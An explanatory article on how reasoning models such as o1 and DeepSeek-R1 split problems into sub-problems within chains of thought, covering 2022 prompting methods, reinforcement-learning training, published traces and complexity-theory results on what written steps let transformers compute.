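# How reasoning models split hard problems into smaller ones, and how reliable long chains of thought are

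## What are reasoning models, and what is decomposition?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work before it gives an answer. Developers train it to do this mostly by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error with rewards. OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Researchers call the intermediate text a chain of thought, and they call a single instance of it a trace. Much of a chain of thought is decomposition, in which the model divides a problem into sub-problems, works on those, and combines their answers into an answer to the whole problem.

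Splitting a problem makes each piece easier but lengthens the chain of thought, which leaves more places for errors. It is therefore hard to discuss how models split problems without also discussing how reliable long chains are.

### Written text as working memory

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On each pass through its network, it takes in all the text so far, called its context, and produces one token, which is added to the context for the next pass. A call is one separate run of a model on its own prompt, and nothing carries over from one call to the next unless someone includes it in the new prompt. For this reason, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the models as functions without memory.

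Within a call, though, the model can look back at everything it has written, so that text can serve as memory. Writing also gives the model more computation. A model that writes T tokens sends its input through T passes in sequence, as *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out, while a direct answer of one token gets a single pass. The computation a model uses while answering is called test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training.

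Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested whether the written numbers act as storage. They trained a small model to multiply long numbers with the steps written out, then changed one number in the middle of a chain and let the model continue. When they replaced a carried 2 with a 4 as the model multiplied 8493 by 7, it wrote 59471, the result of using the false carry, instead of 59451. The words around the numbers mattered much less, since a model trained on chains stripped down to numbers and symbols did about as well. The storage was not perfectly reliable, because when one of the factors was 1, the model often copied the other factor and ignored the altered carry.

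### Three acts in one small sum

Take 17 × 24. A model that answers at once reads the question and puts out 408, with nothing written in between. A model that uses a chain of thought might write this first:

17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 68 = 408

The sum is a toy example. Even the small model that Zhu and colleagues used struggled without a chain of thought only when it had to multiply two three-digit numbers. But the sum is large enough to show three different acts.

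The model first chooses how to split the problem. Here it breaks 24 into 20 and 4, because multiplying by 20 and by 4 is easy. It could also have computed 17 × 25 = 425 and subtracted 17. Splitting the problem into 17 × 23 + 17 × 1 would be valid but nearly useless, since 17 × 23 is no easier than the original question. The model then solves the parts, getting 340 and 68, and combines them by adding.

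Errors in splitting, solving and combining look different in the written work. For 17 × 24, someone who splits both numbers and computes 10 × 20 + 7 × 4 gets 228 because the split is wrong, although each calculation is correct. Someone who splits the problem correctly but takes 17 × 4 to be 64 gets 404. Writing 340 + 68 = 398 is an error in combining two correct parts.

Researchers often make a coarser distinction between planning and execution. Planning means deciding which steps to take, and execution means carrying them out correctly. A step is one unit of work in a chain, such as a lookup, a sum or an inference, and each study defines its own steps. Choosing the split and deciding to add the results are planning, while solving the parts and doing the addition are execution. Drawing on studies from 2024 and 2025, Van Duijn and colleagues describe a "knowing-doing gap" in which a model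 writes a correct algorithm, even as working code, but makes mistakes when it tries to follow the algorithm by hand. They add that people do the same with long division.

### Four prompting methods from 2022

Before anyone trained models to reason at length, researchers prompted ordinary language models to write out chains of thought. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, describes a forerunner, the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, in which models wrote out intermediate computations, mainly for programs. Four prompting methods followed within a year. In all four, people supplied worked examples and the model applied the pattern to a new question, so the model never chose how to split the problem entirely by itself. The methods differ in how much people fixed in advance and in whether all the parts ran in a single model call.

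| Method | What people wrote | What the model chose | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | A few worked solutions | The steps for the new question | One |
| Self-ask | Examples with follow-up questions | Each follow-up question | One, or several with a search tool |
| Least-to-most prompting | Examples of splitting and of solving | The list of sub-problems | Usually several |
| Decomposed prompting | Example programs, and a prompt for each kind of sub-task | The sub-questions and their order | Several |

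Chain-of-thought prompting is the simplest form of decomposition. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) began the prompt with eight arithmetic problems and their worked solutions, then added the new question. This more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and Google PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Van Duijn and colleagues report the rise as 16% to 47%. On problems that need only one operation, the gain was tiny or negative, as one would expect if the benefit comes from splitting the problem. When the model gave its answer before its reasoning, accuracy fell back to about where it had been without any reasoning.

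They also read 50 chains that had led one model to wrong answers. Of these, 46% were almost right, with only a calculation error, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. The rest had major errors of understanding or coherence. So in 2022, planning and execution errors were about equally common.

The same year, Ofir Press and colleagues studied a narrower failure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. To answer "In what year was the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* born?", a model needs to know that John Boyne wrote the book and that he was born in 1971. A model may get both facts right when asked separately and still get the combined question wrong. The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those whose parts it answers correctly. This measure is useful because it separates failures to combine the parts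 from failures to answer them.

The gap has shrunk since 2022, but it remains in newer models. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured it again on four kinds of question, with 100 examples of each. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had a gap of 49%, while o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation that could use up to 2,000 tokens to think, had a gap of 18%. DeepSeek's V3 had a gap of 41%, and its reasoning counterpart, R1, had a gap of 31%. Size alone did not help Meta's Llama 3, which showed no improvement between its versions with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. It is uncertain how much of o4-mini's lead comes from its chain of thought, because OpenAI discloses little about the model and it may have had access to tools.

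Press and colleagues proposed self-ask as a remedy. The examples in the prompt show a follow-up question, its answer, perhaps another follow-up question, and then the phrase "So the final answer is". The model follows the same pattern, so the result of the first lookup is already in the text when it needs the second. All this can happen in one call. *Graph Neural Network Enhanced Retrieval for Question Answering of LLMs* (2024) describes a version with retrieval, which takes several calls because a program fetches passages for each follow-up question and adds them to the prompt.

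Least-to-most prompting made planning and execution separate stages. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) first had the model list the sub-problems from easy to hard. They then gave it these one at a time, with the earlier answers in the prompt. Their best-known result is on SCAN, a test in which a program must turn commands into sequences of actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. On the hardest version, where the test sequences are longer than those meant for training, one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models reached 99.7% with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting.

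The difference is striking, but SCAN commands are easy to split because they have a rigid grammar, and eight examples were enough to show the model how. On GSM8K, where Zhou and colleagues merged the two stages into a single call, the advantage was only 1.5 percentage points (62.4% against 60.9%). It was larger on problems of five or more steps (45.2% against 39.1%), but on two-step problems the method did slightly worse.

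The errors are more telling than the totals, because they fall in different acts on different tasks:

- On SCAN there were 13 failures. In seven of them the model read "after" as "and", so that it joined the parts in the wrong order; in the other six it misapplied "twice" or "thrice".
- On a task of joining up the last letters of a list of words, the model almost always found the right letters. Most of its errors came from dropping or doubling one as it put them together.
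- On GSM8K the trouble lay in the split. Nearly every problem that the method failed became solvable once the researchers wrote the decomposition by hand.

Zhou and colleagues remark that this last finding is unsurprising, since working out the right way to break up a maths problem more or less solves it. It means that on realistic problems, the 2022 methods left the hardest step, breaking up the problem, to the model, with only a few examples as guidance.

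*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) took the separation furthest. One model, the decomposer, writes a small program of sub-questions. A controller, which is ordinary code, sends each sub-question to a handler with its own prompt and examples, and passes the answer back. To join the first letters of "Jack Ryan", for instance, one handler splits the name into words, another picks out the letters, and a third merges them into "J R". A handler can be a language model, a search engine or a further decomposition. Khot and colleagues needed further decomposition because GPT-3 was bad at tasks such as finding the fourth letter of a word. They had it list the letters with their positions first, and then look up number four.

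This gave people fine control over the parts, but they had to write a prompt for each kind of part. Scores from this period can also understate how often a model reached the right answer. With the same system, Khot and colleagues raised accuracy on GSM8K from 36% to 50.6% by adding a second call that extracted the final answer from a finished chain of thought. The reasoning was unchanged, but the old scoring rule had missed correct answers that were worded unexpectedly.

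### Models that learn to choose the split

The examples did not generalize well to other kinds of problems. Zhou and colleagues found that a prompt showing how to break up arithmetic problems does not help with a question such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Someone had to work out how to split each new kind of problem and write it down.

That changed in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. According to the announcement, the model "learns to break down tricky steps into simpler ones" through reinforcement learning, so the user no longer has to supply a pattern.

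OpenAI published few details of the training, but DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The method is reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or programming tasks with tests. The model writes a group of attempts at each question, 16 in DeepSeek's case. The program rewards an attempt if the final answer is right, and training then makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. The size of the change depends on the attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Rare successes count for more than common ones,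 and if all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that question.

DeepSeek first tried this on a model called R1-Zero, without showing it any worked solutions beforehand. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains also grew longer and came to include checks and second approaches that nobody had demonstrated to it. Some of the late growth came after DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, about four fifths of the way through training. DeepSeek rewarded only the right answer and the right format, which required the model to put its reasoning between the proper markers, so a clumsy split that led to the right number earned the same reward as an elegant one.

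## Does o1 re-prompt itself to split a problem?

OpenAI describes o1 as producing a single chain of thought, and any splitting happens inside that text. Its accounts do not support the popular explanation that o1 breaks a problem into parts and then prompts itself with each part in turn. OpenAI keeps the chains hidden, which makes it harder to establish how o1 splits problems. Most of the detailed evidence comes from models whose chains anyone can read.

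### One chain or many prompts?

In its launch post for o1, OpenAI wrote that the model "can produce a long internal chain of thought before responding to the user". It also wrote that o1 learns to break down tricky steps, correct its mistakes, and change approach when the current one is failing. The post does not mention separate prompts. OpenAI's system card for o1, a safety report on the model, has nearly the same sentence about the chain of thought, and OpenAI repeated it for o1's successor, o3.

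Hunter Lightman, one of o1's researchers, gives indirect evidence that no separate program re-prompts the model in the Sequoia Capital podcast *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*. He recalls reading chains in which the model got stuck, wrote that something was wrong and took a step back. He had doubted he would ever see this from a model that just predicts one token after another. His surprise would make little sense if a separate program had been telling the model to try again.

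The stronger claim, that o1 re-prompts itself to split a problem, has no clear origin. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, a popular account, explains o1 with the sum 2+5+4+5−12+7−5. A model can work this out as six small sums, but it can write all six in one text, with no new prompt between them. The closest thing to a source is an openly speculative appendix to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), an evaluation of o1 on planning problems. It suggests that o1 may have learned to pick chains of thought that extend its own prompt, perhaps including chains that set subgoals. The ChatGPT display may also have encouraged the idea. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) describes how users saw a summary of the reasoning, produced by a separate mechanism, in several short stages that would be easy to mistake for a series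 of prompts.

The popular claim is true in one sense, because a sub-question in the chain becomes part of the model's context and affects what follows much as a user's question would. The claim lacks support if it means that a controller, as in decomposed prompting, takes the sub-question out of the chain, starts a new call with it and brings back the answer. Some current products do hand parts of a task to subagents. The difference matters because a new call can leave out earlier dead ends and mistakes, which all stay in the model's context in a single chain.

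People outside OpenAI have written programs that re-prompt o1. In one experiment in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, a separate program checked each block-stacking plan from o1-preview, the early version of o1. If the plan failed, the program sent back the whole problem, rather than a piece of it, along with feedback. On problems that needed at least 20 moves, o1-preview alone solved about 24%, and the combined system solved 98% within seven rounds.

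*Reverse engineering OpenAI o1*, published in the AI newsletter Interconnects soon after the launch, offered a more technical theory. It speculated that o1 generates several candidates for each reasoning step, rates them and continues from the best. The evidence was o1's high price and a chart in which accuracy rose with the logarithm of the computation used. The article also reported that an OpenAI representative had called o1 a "model" and "not a system", and it acknowledged that a single model was a serious possibility. DeepSeek's R1-Zero has since weakened the case for a hidden search by scoring slightly above o1 on AIME with one ordinary chain per problem. This shows that a model can do that well without such a search, but it does not prove that o1 works the same way.

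### How much of the AIME score came from one chain?

The launch post reports three scores for o1 on the 2024 AIME, which has 15 problems. Only the lowest measures how o1 performs with a single chain of thought.

With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74%, or 11.1 problems. When OpenAI ran it 64 times on each problem and took the most common answer, the score rose to 83%. Generating 1,000 attempts per problem and ranking them with a separately learned scoring function raised it to 93%, or 13.9 problems. The extra computation in the last two results happens outside the chain and doesn't split problems, since each attempt starts over on the whole problem.

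An appendix to the post shows how little voting explains of o1's lead over GPT-4o:

| Model | One attempt | Most common of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

(The main text of the post puts GPT-4o at 12% instead of 9.3%.) Voting adds about 4 points for GPT-4o and 9 for o1, while o1 beats GPT-4o by 65 points on a single attempt. Similarly, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a vote among 16 attempts raised R1-Zero's score by about 9 points, to 86.7%.

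OpenAI also disclosed the steps it used outside the model to get its programming results. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, it trained a version of o1 further on programming, sampled many candidate programs for each problem and chose 50 to submit. That system scored 213 points, while choosing submissions at random would have scored about 156 on average. OpenAI described this selection in some detail but described no similar process for splitting problems. This is only weak evidence that o1 doesn't re-prompt itself to split them, because OpenAI left out so much else about o1.

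### A published chain, from start to finish

When OpenAI launched o1-preview, it published a handful of the model's complete chains, including one in which the model solves a cipher. The prompt contains an example, in which "oyfjdnisdr rtqwainr acxz mynzbhhx" stands for "Think step by step", and a second message of six words to decode. OpenAI's *Lära sig resonera med LLM:er* (2024), the Swedish version of the launch post, includes GPT-4o's attempt at the same prompt. GPT-4o split the message into words and then asked the user for more rules.

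The table follows the main sub-problems in the chain that OpenAI published for o1-preview.

| Sub-problem | What the model writes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| How does the example decode? | Calls this "the first part" of the task | Posed |
| How do the two texts line up? | Counts letters and finds each coded word twice as long as the plain one | Solved |
| Is the message in every other letter? | Takes o, f, d, i, d from the first word, which do not match "Think" | Dropped |
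| How does the pair "oy" give T? | Tries a sum, a difference and a remainder after division by 26 | Dropped |
| The same question again | Averages the letters' places in the alphabet: (15 + 25) / 2 = 20, which is T | Solved |
| Does the rule hold elsewhere? | Checks the other 14 pairs in the example | Solved |
| What does each word of the message say? | Decodes the six words one at a time | Solved |
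| What is the whole message? | Joins the words into "There are three R's in strawberry" | Combined |

The model separated finding the rule from applying it, then used each result to choose what to try next. Least-to-most prompting would instead require a full list of sub-problems at the start. The search was not very efficient. Early on, the model wrote that the letter positions in "oy" add up to 40 and that T is the 20th letter, but it did not identify 20 as half of 40. It found that T is the average of o and y only after trying several other ideas and working out that o is five letters before T and y is five letters after.

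The model had the most trouble counting the letters in the last coded word, which should have been routine. The word has 20 letters, but the model wrote that it had 22 and so expected an English word of 11. It divided the letters into pairs several times, and the count came out wrong each time. Then it numbered the letters from 1 to 20, one per line, dropped the false count and decoded "strawberry". Splitting the word further, into single letters, repaired an error in execution. The answer written for the user omits all of this and presents the method in five tidy steps.

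*Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) interprets the same chain similarly, with the model moving to the next subtask when one works and trying an alternative or a correction when one fails. The example shows that o1-preview could divide a problem within one text, with no sign of a new prompt. It cannot show how typical this was, because OpenAI chose which chains to publish, and this one ended in the right answer.

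### What outsiders cannot see

Apart from those examples, outside researchers have had little to study. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) used the one measurement OpenAI provided, the number of tokens in each hidden chain, which indicates how long o1 worked but not what it did. *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) counted reasoning patterns in 20 to 30 samples from each of several benchmarks and ranked "divide and conquer" among the three that mattered most to o1's performance. The samples are small, and because the raw chains are hidden, the count has to rely on what o1 displays.

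It is therefore unknown how often o1 splits a problem, how often its first split is a bad one, and what examples it was trained on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (June 2026) still described the full technical details of o1 and o3 as proprietary. It adds that the training rewarded only the quality of the final answer. Consistent with this, OpenAI's chief scientist later wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the company hid o1-preview's chain of thought to protect it from pressure to look acceptable, and has tried ever since not to supervise the reasoning process. A secondary reason for hiding it was to prevent competitors from copying the model.

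The question about o1 is also becoming historical, because OpenAI has withdrawn o1-preview from its API and marked o1 as deprecated. According to Pachocki, the reasoning of OpenAI's current models increasingly blends with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. A single self-contained chain therefore describes their reasoning less well.

### How DeepSeek-R1 divides a problem

DeepSeek lets anyone read R1's chains, and it published much more about training than OpenAI did for o1. At one point in training, R1-Zero's use of the word "wait" rose sharply, a sign of its habit of rechecking its work. In one example DeepSeek published, the model is partway through an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts over.

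But R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, *DeepSeek-R1* describes a longer process for R1 itself:

1. DeepSeek collected thousands of chains in a conversational style and trained its base model, V3, to imitate them.
2. It applied reinforcement learning as before, with an added reward for keeping to one language. This made the chains more readable but slightly lowered performance.
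3. It used the resulting model to generate a much larger set of examples, filtered them, and trained on those together with examples that did not involve reasoning.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the third stage of R1's training started again from the base model and used about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. It also reports that the chains in the first stage included some from R1-Zero that human annotators had corrected. Because people selected and edited some of the text that R1 learned from, it would be wrong to treat everything in its chains as a result of reinforcement learning.

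Marjanović and colleagues then looked for a common structure in the chains. They read a number of them by hand, defined the stages they saw, and had GPT-4o label 400 chains, whose labels they inspected themselves. The chains came from four kinds of task: maths problems, questions with misleading context, grammatically confusing sentences and harmful requests. They found four stages:

- In the problem definition, the model restates the task, often ending with a phrase such as "I need to find".
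- In the "bloom cycle", it divides the problem into sub-problems and works through them to an interim answer. This is usually the longest cycle.
- In the "reconstruction cycles", it goes back over the interim answer or the split behind it. There may be none of these or many.
- In the final decision, it states that it is confident and gives an answer.

In one problem, for example, a robe takes two bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber, and the task is to find the total. In the bloom cycle, R1 works out the blue fiber (2 bolts), then the white (1 bolt), and adds them to get 3. It then reconsiders three times what "half that much" might refer to, and gets 3 each time.

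On a harder problem, R1 changes the split itself. The task is to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas must sit together. R1 first treats the three as a single block. That leaves six units, which can go round the table in 5! = 120 ways, and the three friends can change places within the block in 3! = 6 ways, so R1 gets 720, which is correct. But it then tries a different split, in which it fixes Pierre's seat and puts the other two on either side of him, and gets 2 × 120 = 240. This leaves out the arrangements where Pierre sits at one end of the group. Many cycles later, R1 tries another split and gets 480. Marjanović and colleagues call a new attempt like this a "re-bloom". Re-blooms are most common early in a chain but can also occur much later.

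They conclude that R1 "plans as it executes". Unlike least-to-most prompting, an open-ended chain lets the model revise a bad split when the results look wrong. The model can also replace a good split with a bad one, as in the seating problem.

o1's hidden chains may not look like R1's. When Marjanović and colleagues later examined two other open models on maths problems, Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, reasoned much as R1 does. But gpt-oss, which comes from OpenAI, the company that made o1, had a very different pattern.

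### Where the habit of splitting comes from

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a habit that already appears in some successful attempts. This suggests that a model's behavior before reinforcement learning should matter a great deal. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*.

They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two small models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores. After about 30 of the 250 training steps, Qwen began to write much longer answers and its accuracy climbed. It finished at about 60%, while Llama reached 30%.

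To explain the difference, Gandhi and colleagues had another model count four habits in the text:

- subgoal setting, or dividing the problem into manageable steps;
- verification, or checking intermediate results;
- backtracking, or giving up an approach that is failing;
- backward chaining, or working from the target back to the given numbers.

Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama even before the reinforcement learning. A Llama with 70 billion parameters showed more of them than the small one but still rarely backtracked.

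That is only a correlation, and the two models differ in many other ways. To test whether the habits mattered, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen habits. They briefly trained Llama on these solutions, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or outperformed Qwen. As a control, they used chains that were as long as the real ones but contained only placeholder tokens. Llama stayed at 30–35%, so extra length alone did not help.

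Most surprisingly, Llama improved just as much from examples that displayed the habits but ended in wrong answers as from examples that ended in correct ones. This makes some sense, because the later reinforcement learning rewarded right answers anyway, and Llama lacked a way of working that sometimes produced them.

The results for decomposition are weaker than the headline result. When the examples displayed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. Subgoal setting persisted when the examples combined it with backtracking alone. The decline probably occurred because Countdown uses few numbers and rewards trying many combinations quickly, so naming intermediate goals helps little. Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful habits to vary with the task. The experiment is good evidence that starting habits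 matter, but it covers only one game and models that were small even in 2025, so it can't reliably show which habits matter for a task such as a long proof.

The researchers also looked for the habits in the text that models learn from first. Backtracking and verification were rare in a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages. The researchers selected pages that contained the four habits and had a model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning. After training on 8.3 million tokens of this material and then reinforcement learning, Llama again reached Qwen's level. A control set of the same size, made from pages without the habits, brought little improvement. So a model's tendency to split and recheck problems can depend on fairly small amounts of ordinary text.

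*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) used a language model to count explicit cases of subgoal setting, backtracking and answer verification in each chain. Such counts depend on what a model writes out, and training can change that. Late in the Countdown experiment, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it hit the target. It was still checking its work, but a count of explicit checks would have missed this.

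## Why can writing out sub-problems let a model solve more?

Researchers have two main explanations. One is that a language model can do only a limited number of operations in a row before it produces a token, and writing down an intermediate result lets it continue from there. The other is that a model may have learned how A relates to B and how B relates to C without ever seeing A and C together in its training data, so writing down B lets it connect them.

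### Following five cups

Nearly all language models are transformers, which are neural networks built from a stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many operations can depend on one another in a single pass. Within a layer, the network processes all the tokens at once. A transformer can therefore do a lot of work in parallel but only a fixed amount in sequence, however long the input is.

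Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row with a ball under C. Someone makes five swaps, and the question is where the ball ends up. This is easy for anyone who writes down the row after each swap:

| Positions swapped | Row afterwards | Position of the ball |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | C B D A E | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | C D B A E | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | A D B C E | 4 |
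| 4 and 5 | A D B E C | 5 |

Each line depends only on the line above it and one swap, so no line is harder than another, even in a list of 5,000 swaps.

A model that answers at once has to combine all the swaps in one pass. It doesn't have to go through them one by one, because it could merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. That takes about ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. But the number of rounds grows with the list, and the number of layers does not. Most complexity theorists believe that no method gets by with a fixed number of rounds. (With four cups or fewer, such a method exists.)

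In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a version of this task in which each move can rearrange all five items. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five positions. Models that learned to write the arrangement after each move did well.

Those models also got more information in training, since they saw all the intermediate arrangements. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same arrangements without being able to read them back. These models could not solve the five-item task, though the same kind of training worked reasonably well for adding numbers modulo 7, which is easy to do in parallel. So the benefit on the five-item task came from reading the intermediate results back.

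### What becomes possible with more steps

To make such claims exact, theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from an input to the output. Four classes of problems matter here, and in each of them the number of gates or operations may grow only as fast as some fixed power of the input length:

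- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input.
- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate has at most two inputs. The five-cup problem is in this class, and David Barrington proved in 1986 that it is as hard as anything in it.
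- P contains everything that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰ under realistic limits on numerical precision, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). But nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, so theorems about what a transformer cannot do usually depend on a widely held but unproven conjecture.

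Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved an early result of this kind in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, for two school tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, for any fixed number of layers there is a length beyond which no transformer of reasonable size can give the answers directly. But a transformer with five layers can write out a correct solution to an arithmetic expression of any length by simplifying one operation at a time, and four layers are enough for the equations. The proofs use arithmetic modulo a prime to keep the numbers from growing. Feng and colleagues explain the result by the "effective depth" of the whole computation, which grows with the length of the solution because each written token goes back in as input.

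They extended the argument to dynamic programming, which solves a large problem through a chain of overlapping sub-problems. For example, the smallest number of edits needed to turn one word into another can be computed from the answers for shorter beginnings of the same two words. A transformer that writes out its steps can carry out such a chain in general. For some of these problems, a transformer cannot give the answer directly if the same conjecture holds.

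Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how much each additional step buys. Their results, for a slightly idealized transformer of fixed size, depend on how the number of steps grows with the input length n:

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n (10 for n = 1,000) | Hardly more |
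| About n (1,000) | Anything a finite automaton can solve, including the five cups |
| About n² (1,000,000) | Whether one point in a network of one-way links leads to another |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The cup game has 120 states, one for each possible order of the cups. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. They also consider it impractical to run a large model for the number of steps that many problems in P would need.

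The proof for P has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer writes one token for each move, so its chain of thought is a complete log of the computation. It has no tape, but it can reconstruct the symbol it needs from this log. It adds up all the earlier moves to find its current position, looks for the last time it was there, and reads what it wrote then.

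Li and colleagues proved a similar result for circuits. With T written steps, a transformer can imitate any circuit of T gates by writing the value of one gate at a time. It can then use each written value as easily as the original input. This also explains an experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which a model that wrote a row of dots in place of its reasoning did no better than when it answered directly. The dots took up as many tokens as the reasoning would have, but they recorded no intermediate results for the model to use.

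Most of these impossibility results rest on conjectures. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes an exception, a theorem by Chen and colleagues about applying L functions one after another. A transformer with L layers cannot do this directly if H × d × p is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where H is the number of attention heads, d their dimension, p the numerical precision and n the length of the prompt. Even for a two-layer model in which H × d × p is 1,000, far less than in any real model, the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 10⁷⁶⁸ tokens. These impossibility results describe how difficulty grows, but they can't be used to calculate where a particular model will fail.

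Each step also has to be small enough for the model to do. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a six-layer model split problems such as 983 × 43 into (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3) and generally got the single-digit products and the zeros right. But the format then required it to add all the products, up to nine, in one step. It scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication, although it could add two numbers almost perfectly. The researchers attribute the failure to the small number of layers. That is plausible but unproven, since a circuit of fixed depth can add many numbers at once and different training might have helped.

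### Linking facts that never appear together

Depth does not explain every case. The question "What is the climate of France's capital?" needs only two lookups, which a deep network has more than enough layers to perform. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) uses this example to explain how the benefit of writing out steps can come from the training data. An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages link France directly to the climate of its capital. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then rely on two connections that were common in its training data.

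The same idea works for probabilities. Suppose A influences B and B influences C, and each is either 0 or 1. The training data contains many examples of A with B and of B with C, but none of A with C. From these, a model can learn that B is 1 in 90% of cases where A is 1, and that C is 1 in 80% of cases where B is 1 and in 10% of cases where B is 0. The probability that C is 1 when A is 1 is then

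0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

A model that predicts C directly from A has no examples to learn from. Prystawski and colleagues found that it tends to answer with how often C is 1 overall instead. If A is 1 half the time, and B is 1 in 10% of cases where A is 0, that frequency is 0.45.

They proved that going through the intermediate variables reduces this bias for simple chains, then tested the idea on larger networks of 100 randomly linked variables. For each network, they trained a small transformer on a million samples, each of which included only a cluster of neighbouring variables. They also picked 25 pairs of strongly related variables in each network and never included both members of a pair in the same sample. They then gave the model the value of one member and asked for the probability of the other.

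The model did much better on these pairs when it first generated values for other variables. It chose useful ones without help, and its estimates were about as accurate as when the researchers supplied the ideal intermediate variables. Irrelevant variables did not help. The advantage depended on the training data:

- When samples showed nearly all the variables at once, intermediate steps brought no substantial gain.
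- When the clusters came from a different network, so that variables that appeared together had little to do with one another, the model never learned reliable links to chain together.
- For strongly related pairs that did appear together in the local samples, direct answers were already close to perfect.

Combining local data with written steps also reduced the amount of training needed. Another model, which saw all the variables, including the 25 pairs, and answered directly, needed more than three times as much training to reach the same accuracy.

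The experiment used artificial data with binary variables, and each estimate averaged ten chains. Estimates from only a few chains were much noisier. Still, the experiment isolates a benefit of writing out sub-problems that is unrelated to long computations. This benefit also suggests a natural explanation for the compositionality gap on two-part questions.

### How many tokens does a problem need?

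In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) study how many steps a problem requires. They use an abstraction of how information flows inside the model, called a bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. Wherever the input is cut in two, a BAPO can carry information from the first part to the second in only two ways: a summary of a few bits, which it must compute without knowing what the second part contains, and a few individual tokens, which it looks up once it does know. A problem is easy for a BAPO if it can be solved within the same limits however long the input gets, and hard otherwise.

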